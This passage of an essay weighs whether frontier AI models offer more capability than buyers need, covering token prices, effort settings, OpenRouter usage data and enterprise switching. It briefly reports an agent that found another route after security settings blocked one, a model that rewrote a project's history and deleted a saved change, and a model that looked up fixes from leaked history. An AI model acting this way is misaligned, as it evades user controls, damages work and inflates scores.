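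Listed prices are a poor guide to total cost, as Goedecke says. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, in one case 28 times more. However, *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that the comparison treats cost separately from quality. The model with the lower total cost may also give worse answers.

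The software around the model also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites research in which the cost of adding the same feature to a program, with the same model and review process, varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software around the model. In another experiment, removing 38.4% of the text that an agent's tools returned raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing.

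So premise 5 fails for some models on some jobs, where a stronger model finishes the same work for less. Where it costs more, the extra money is worth paying if

extra cost per task < reduction in error rate × cost of an error

On difficult mathematics problems, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models that reason before answering were better value once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. But if the cheaper model makes no errors that a more expensive one would avoid, even a small extra expense is a loss.

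### How fast the price is falling

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval: 10% to 59%), while the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The whole fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. A buyer who stayed with the same model saved only about 7% a year.

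Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper work, because newer models may use more tokens per task. An earlier version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price of a completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November version because the data don't establish it. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Three ways of calculating the yearly change in that price give a rise of 36%, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and all three are consistent with no change.

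Other researchers have measured something narrower, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed test score, and found that it is falling rapidly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a fall of about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Zhu's data on tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's study, so they can't confirm or refute its findings.

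If Roodman's trend continues, the price of a given level of performance will fall to a tenth of its current level in about 11 months, so surplus intelligence that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. But a model that is just good enough will also be far cheaper by then, so a buyer whose needs don't change could still save money by choosing it.

### The invoice test

A stronger model may also do worse work. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test led by its author, Rui Yang Teo, and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built a system of AI agents to investigate invoice errors for a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. The system passes cases it can't resolve to a person. They ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

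The premium combination, which had the strongest reasoning model and an expensive model for reading documents, resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure was in spotting duplicate invoices, where the model had to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo argues that the premium model thought too much and hedged over borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

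The premium and mid-priced combinations are only four invoices apart. If two equally good systems disagreed about four invoices, one or the other would get all four right about one time in eight. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking.

The scoring may also have favoured less cautious models. It counted invoices that the system resolved without help, and the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, so caution could only lower the score. In real work, asking a person about a doubtful match takes a few minutes, while a wrong decision could lead the company to pay a supplier twice.

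If Teo's explanation is right, the premium model could reason far better than the job required but was worse at settling borderline cases. A clear instruction for handling borderline matches might have fixed that. Rerunning the model with one would show how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the way the researchers used it.

Too little capability can also be expensive. The fourth combination kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. The reasoning model then needed about 68% more computation per invoice because it first had to clean up badly extracted text.

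### Thinking for too long

Many models have an *effort* setting that controls how much they reason before they answer or act. Researchers can test Teo's explanation by varying this setting on a single model, although raising it isn't the same as switching to a more capable model.

Extra effort can only add cost when a model already does a task perfectly. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on two software tasks at five effort levels. The model got full marks every time, but on one task the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The researchers had chosen one of the tasks because the model had scored 29 out of 31 on it and seemed to have room to improve, but faults in their own checks had caused the two missing points.

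Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found the same pattern in eight models. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of programming tasks of this kind rose from 27 cents to $1.24 per task, partly because the agent took almost twice as many steps.

Too little reasoning can also be wasteful. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna took about four times as many steps as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much. In one *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) test, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. These results give some support to Goedecke's idea that a model can save money by reaching the answer sooner.

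In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that long reasoning can make answers worse. They told models that someone had two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest.

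The DeepSeek figures are weaker evidence, because a model that is already confused may write more. Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers raised its reasoning budget, so the extra reasoning does seem to have caused that drop. But Gema and colleagues had to design special tasks to find the effect. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and in another of their tasks, giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed the problem.

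Opus 4 could do far harder mathematics than counting two pieces of fruit, but it lacked the ability to ignore irrelevant information. A model that was better at ignoring it would be more capable and make fewer of these mistakes.

More recent models usually do as well or better with more effort. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons, but when *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on using a computer, higher effort helped five and made no clear difference to four. It harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3% because it used up its limit of 20 steps on repetitive reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as coworkers, raising effort from the lowest level to the highest improved Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5.

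Sun and colleagues found tasks that models solved at low effort and failed at high effort. Out of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at the setting above "high" that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved. However, the researchers ran each task only once per setting. When they ran a different set of tasks four times, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

The researchers also found that some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up answers. One set of programming tasks accidentally included each project's history, which could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest effort setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77% to 59%.

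A buyer can avoid much of the waste by starting at the lowest effort and trying the highest only if the work fails a check, much as routing does with different models. Compared with always using the highest effort, this reduced the median cost by 15.5% on the corrected programming tasks and 41.5% on science questions. It also solved at least as many tasks, as expected, because a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

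Without a reliable check, a buyer may never find out that they are overpaying. If a model succeeds at high effort, the buyer can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. A car owner has the same problem when a mechanic replaces a part that may not have needed replacing.

Extra thinking also takes time. Sun and colleagues valued users' time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost of using GPT-5.6 Terra on one set of computer tasks, at every setting. This assumes users do nothing else while they wait, which is often false.

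### The two-line fix

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) gives the full story of the unwanted scrollbar that Raffel uses to argue for weaker models. Willison gave Fable a screenshot and one line of instructions, then stepped away. Fable tried to reproduce the bug in several browsers, wrote its own test pages, worked out how to screenshot browser windows and built a small web server to collect measurements. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full prices.

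Willison's account gives some support to Raffel's view that a weaker model with the right tools would have done better. Fable triggered a safeguard partway through the job, and the session switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which soon found the fix and tested it. But Opus 4.8 was using methods that Fable had just worked out, so the case also shows that a stronger model can supply the right tools.

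The $12 may not have been too much. At the average American wage, it pays for about 22 minutes of work. A developer who knew the code might have fixed the scrollbar faster, but might have taken an hour, since the bug did not show up in the first browsers Fable tried.

Still, Fable probably did more than it needed to, and Willison was partly to blame. He set no limit on time or cost, and he had little reason to because his subscription included a generous allowance. He could have asked for a likely cause first and allowed browser tests only if that didn't help. But a good human engineer would probably have asked before spending that much effort on a scrollbar. Judging how much work a problem deserves is also a skill, and Fable seems to have been worse at it than at programming.

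The same session shows how surplus capability can create risk. When the computer's security settings blocked one way of finding a browser window, Fable found another, although nobody had asked it to control a browser. It did no harm, but Willison warns that if malicious instructions hidden in some code had taken over the session, it could have gone a long way towards stealing his data. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, extra effort did cause damage. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 rewrote a project's history and deleted a saved change it should have kept, while a run at lower effort passed. A more capable system may also make fewer mistakes, and Willison thinks Fable is probably better at spotting malicious instructions. If a stronger model goes wrong half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm is 50% higher. Users can reduce the damage without switching to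 a weaker model by limiting which files and accounts the system can reach.

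## What buyers of AI models choose

If surplus intelligence is worthless, the people paying for it should eventually notice and buy something cheaper. Clayton Christensen thought that market leaders often cause this switch by improving their products for their most demanding customers, who also pay the most, until the products do more than ordinary customers can use. After this overshooting, ordinary customers won't pay for further improvements, and companies have to compete on price or convenience.

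Chris Selland, who writes the newsletter Differential Factor, describes the next stage in the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (November 2026). A rival offers a simpler, cheaper product that the leaders dismiss as inferior. It stays behind the best product, but it improves quickly at what customers now care about, such as cost and speed, and gradually takes over most of the volume. Selland had seen something like this himself when he built a system to forecast the World Cup and found that it didn't need a frontier model. (Football matches depend so much on chance that this may not be surprising.)

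If frontier models are already more capable than buyers need, buyers should be unwilling to pay much more for a better one, and use of the most expensive models should stall or shrink. A growing market share for cheap models isn't enough to show that this is happening, because the growth may come from new customers. If 100 law firms use an expensive model and a cheap one then attracts 900 shops that had never used AI, the expensive model's share of customers falls from 100% to 10% even though none of its customers has left.

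### Six weeks of data

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to about 400 models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. For *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026), Selland collected these figures daily from early August to mid-September. About 80% of the volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens (the text a model reads), and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

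Output tokens, the text a model writes, usually cost more than input tokens. By output price, only 57% of the same traffic went to models under $1, and 10.5% went to models above $5. Selland considers output more important because he thinks most of the money goes there. That may not be true of agents. In OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), 99% of the tokens that agents used in October were input, and an average output token cost 28 times as much as a cached input token, one that the provider had stored from an earlier step. On those averages, output would make up at most about 22% of an agent's bill.

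Neither measure shows how much each group of models earned. If the cheap 80% of tokens cost an average of 30 cents per million and the expensive 3.3% averaged $6, the expensive tokens would bring in about $20 for every $24 from the cheap ones.

Selland found that price cuts to one model explained what he had first taken for a clear case of overshooting. In five weeks the weekly volume on the platform grew by 68%, from 74 trillion tokens to 124 trillion, while the volume for models priced at $5 or more fell by 34%, or 1.53 trillion tokens. On August 18 one company had cut the price of one model from $5 to $2.50, and four days later it cut the price again to $2. Buyers were still using 1.64 trillion tokens a week on that model, but it no longer counted as expensive. If its price had stayed at $5, the volume in the top group would have risen by 2%.

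Even with that correction, the top group's share would have fallen from 6.1% to about 3.7%, because almost all the growth was in cheaper models. The 60% price cut may also be evidence that buyers would no longer pay the old price, but the company may instead have made it because the model had become cheaper to run. Usage figures can't show which explanation is right.

Several expensive models also seemed to lose all their users because OpenRouter lists only the 50 most used models separately, so a model that drops to 51st place disappears from the list. Buyers of four models that dropped out had moved to the next versions. The old versions had handled a total of 1.07 trillion tokens a week, and their successors arrived with 1.09 trillion.

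Selland concludes that nobody can yet tell from usage whether frontier models are more capable than users need. Cheap models were gaining share mainly from mid-priced models rather than the most expensive ones, which looks to him more like ordinary price competition.

### Open-weight and closed models over a year

OpenRouter's own report covers a longer period, from December 2025 to November 2026, and 3.13 quadrillion tokens. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Buyers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. If that share and the 78% apply to the same week, buyers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

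Use of closed models and spending on them grew even as their share of tokens fell. The platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first of those weeks and 250 trillion in the last, so the closed models' volume rose from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion. Total spending rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received all the spending in January, spending on them would have risen about sixfold.

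Buyers still pay for closed models, but this doesn't show that they are paying for extra intelligence. Being closed is only a rough sign that a model has more intelligence than a task requires. Some closed models are cheap. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that a typical agent run costs 100 times as much with Claude Opus 5 as with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also closed. More importantly, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics paper, found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. So a buyer who pays ten times as much for a closed model may get no extra intelligence, and may be paying for reliability or out of habit.

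Tokens are also a poor way to count tasks. OpenRouter classifies users as agents or humans by how they behave, and in November agents used 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. The average agent request in October used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human one, because agents send their earlier work back to the model at each step. In January agents paid $1.00 per million tokens and humans paid 82 cents. By November agents paid 12 cents and humans paid 41 cents. 东方财富网's *Token都花在哪儿了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, attributes the overall fall in price partly to wider caching and partly to work moving to cheaper models. Only the move to cheaper models is evidence of how much intelligence buyers want.

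A single model can also change the totals a lot. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about six times as many as the next model, even after its usage fell 28%. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, came fourth.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical buyers either. A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in these figures. Ramp tracks what its business customers spend, and in July, 6.1% of those that paid for AI paid for a platform offering open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated (Fortune, 2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026) that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, while Anthropic's stock market filing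 shows 13.6-fold growth in sales. Anthropic is known for expensive models and could hardly have grown that much if most of its customers had decided that a cheap one was enough.

### How buyers respond to price

Buyers whose AI model is more intelligent than their tasks require should readily switch to a cheaper one. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged, because the extra use makes up for the lower price.

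Estimates of how much the use of AI models responds to price vary widely. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a 10% price cut brings only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. OpenRouter's own measure for 2026 was far higher. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

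The 2025 figure probably understates how sensitive buyers are to price, and the 2026 figures probably overstate it. The 2025 figure comes from comparing cheap models with expensive ones, and cheap models are often worse, which puts buyers off despite the low price. The 2026 figures track use across the whole platform over time, and use would have grown even at constant prices as agents spread and models improved.

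*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* tracks the daily prices that different providers charge for the same model, so quality stays the same. It finds a short-run price elasticity of demand just above 1. This figure includes buyers who switched providers without using AI more than before.

In the four weeks to mid-November, token use on OpenRouter was 39% higher than in the previous four weeks, but spending hardly changed. Spending is flat because the price elasticity of demand is approaching 1, not falling "ever closer to zero", as Kedrosky (2026) writes in *Chart of the Day*. At zero, buyers would use no more tokens however cheap they became. Flat spending could mean that buyers have enough intelligence, but OpenRouter suggests that they may just be managing costs more urgently. We'd need to know how much more buyers would pay for a better model, and none of these elasticities measures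 that.

*GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an OpenRouter post, reports that two discounted OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, increased their share of tokens from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of that gain came out of other companies' share. If buyers switched from better models, the extra quality was worth less to them than the discount. But some of the gain may have come from new work, which would reduce rivals' share even if they lost no users. The post says token use rose at most of the main model makers, although it fell at Anthropic.

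### Staying with a model that works

Besides prices, Aubakirova and colleagues looked at how long people keep using a model. They found that some groups of early users stay far longer than people who arrive later, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect. They attribute it to the model fitting those users' needs early on. Tunguz (2025) reports that most models lose 60–70% of their users in the first month, while a few keep 40–50%.

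This is roughly how buyers who require a fixed minimum quality would behave. They would try models until one was good enough and then ignore later improvements. If so, extra capability is very valuable to buyers still looking for a good enough model but worthless to those who have found one. But people also stay because switching models is a lot of work, as Lindy found when it left Claude, so the finding can't show that the users who stayed had nothing to gain from a better model.

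The study also said that the split between open and closed models had reached an equilibrium, with open-weight models at roughly 30% of tokens. Within a year their share had risen to 78%, so the loyalty of particular users in 2025 did not keep the overall split stable.

### AT&T

The telecoms company AT&T had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, call transcription and coding, and began looking for cheaper ones as its costs rose. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that open models made up 20% of the company's AI use by May and 40% by early September. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, said the share might reach 60% in the coming months and that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year.

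Much of the work AT&T has moved to open models has a fairly clear limit on how well it can be done. AT&T customises these models to transcribe calls and help with customer service, and a transcript can't be better than an exact record of what the callers said. The company processes about 45 billion tokens a day and moves a task when accuracy doesn't noticeably drop, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. On tasks like these, AT&T is acting on the class claim, that extra intelligence adds nothing within a limited class of tasks.

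AT&T hasn't accepted the claim that intelligence beyond what a task requires has no value. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company plans to keep spending about the same amount each year on its staff's use of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A buyer who thought the extra capability was useless would cut that spending, and if prices keep falling, the same budget will buy more each year. Jerry Tang, whose company sells access to many models, said that closed models remain the best for heavy-duty tasks such as coding, while open ones often do very well at simple, specialised tasks.

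The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, told reporters that frontier models such as Claude Fable were already capable enough for about 90% of its tasks, 机器之心 reports. If he is right, better models could improve at most the other 10%. But his estimate doesn't show that a cheaper model could do the 90%, since a model can be good enough for a task without being more capable than the task requires.

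### Capability chosen and capability required

Overshooting occurs when sellers supply more capability than customers need. Selland points out that usage data show only the capability customers choose. A firm that uses Claude Fable to sort its post, for example, may be paying for far more than it needs. He thinks companies tend to overpay out of habit and caution, because "nobody gets fired for buying the expensive option".

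Buyers can also choose a model that isn't capable enough for the task. A firm may use a cheap model to check contracts and not find out for years that the model has missed important clauses. That firm looks the same in the usage data as one whose cheap model does the job perfectly. So the large share of tokens that goes to cheap models could understate or overstate how much work they can do well.

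Selland therefore proposes a test that measures requirements directly:

1. Take real business jobs, such as pulling particular details out of documents, sorting items into categories or writing database queries.
2. Decide what result would be good enough for each job, and publish that threshold before running anything.
3. Run each job on the whole range of models, from the most capable down.
4. Find the cheapest model that meets the threshold.

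It matters whether the tester sets the threshold before seeing the scores. If a cheap model scores 96% and an expensive one 98%, a tester who knows this can make the expensive model look necessary by setting the threshold at 97%, or wasteful by setting it at 95%.

Setting a threshold can still lead a buyer to misjudge surplus intelligence. Suppose a firm wants to read the due dates on 1,000 invoices and decides in advance that 98% accuracy is enough.

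| Model | Correct dates | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96% | $1 |
| Medium | 98.5% | $4 |
| Large | 99.5% | $12 |

Under this test, the firm would choose the medium model. But the large one makes ten fewer mistakes for another $8, so it is the better buy if a mistake costs more than 80 cents. A model that is "good enough" in this test is acceptable, but it may still fall short of the task requirement, the point beyond which better performance has no further use. To find that point, the firm would have to keep the scores of the models above the threshold and work out what their remaining mistakes cost.

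The jobs Selland names are short and well defined, so small models will probably do well on many of them. A fair test of whether frontier models have overshot would also need to include the long coding jobs that agents now do, where it is much harder to say in advance what counts as good enough.
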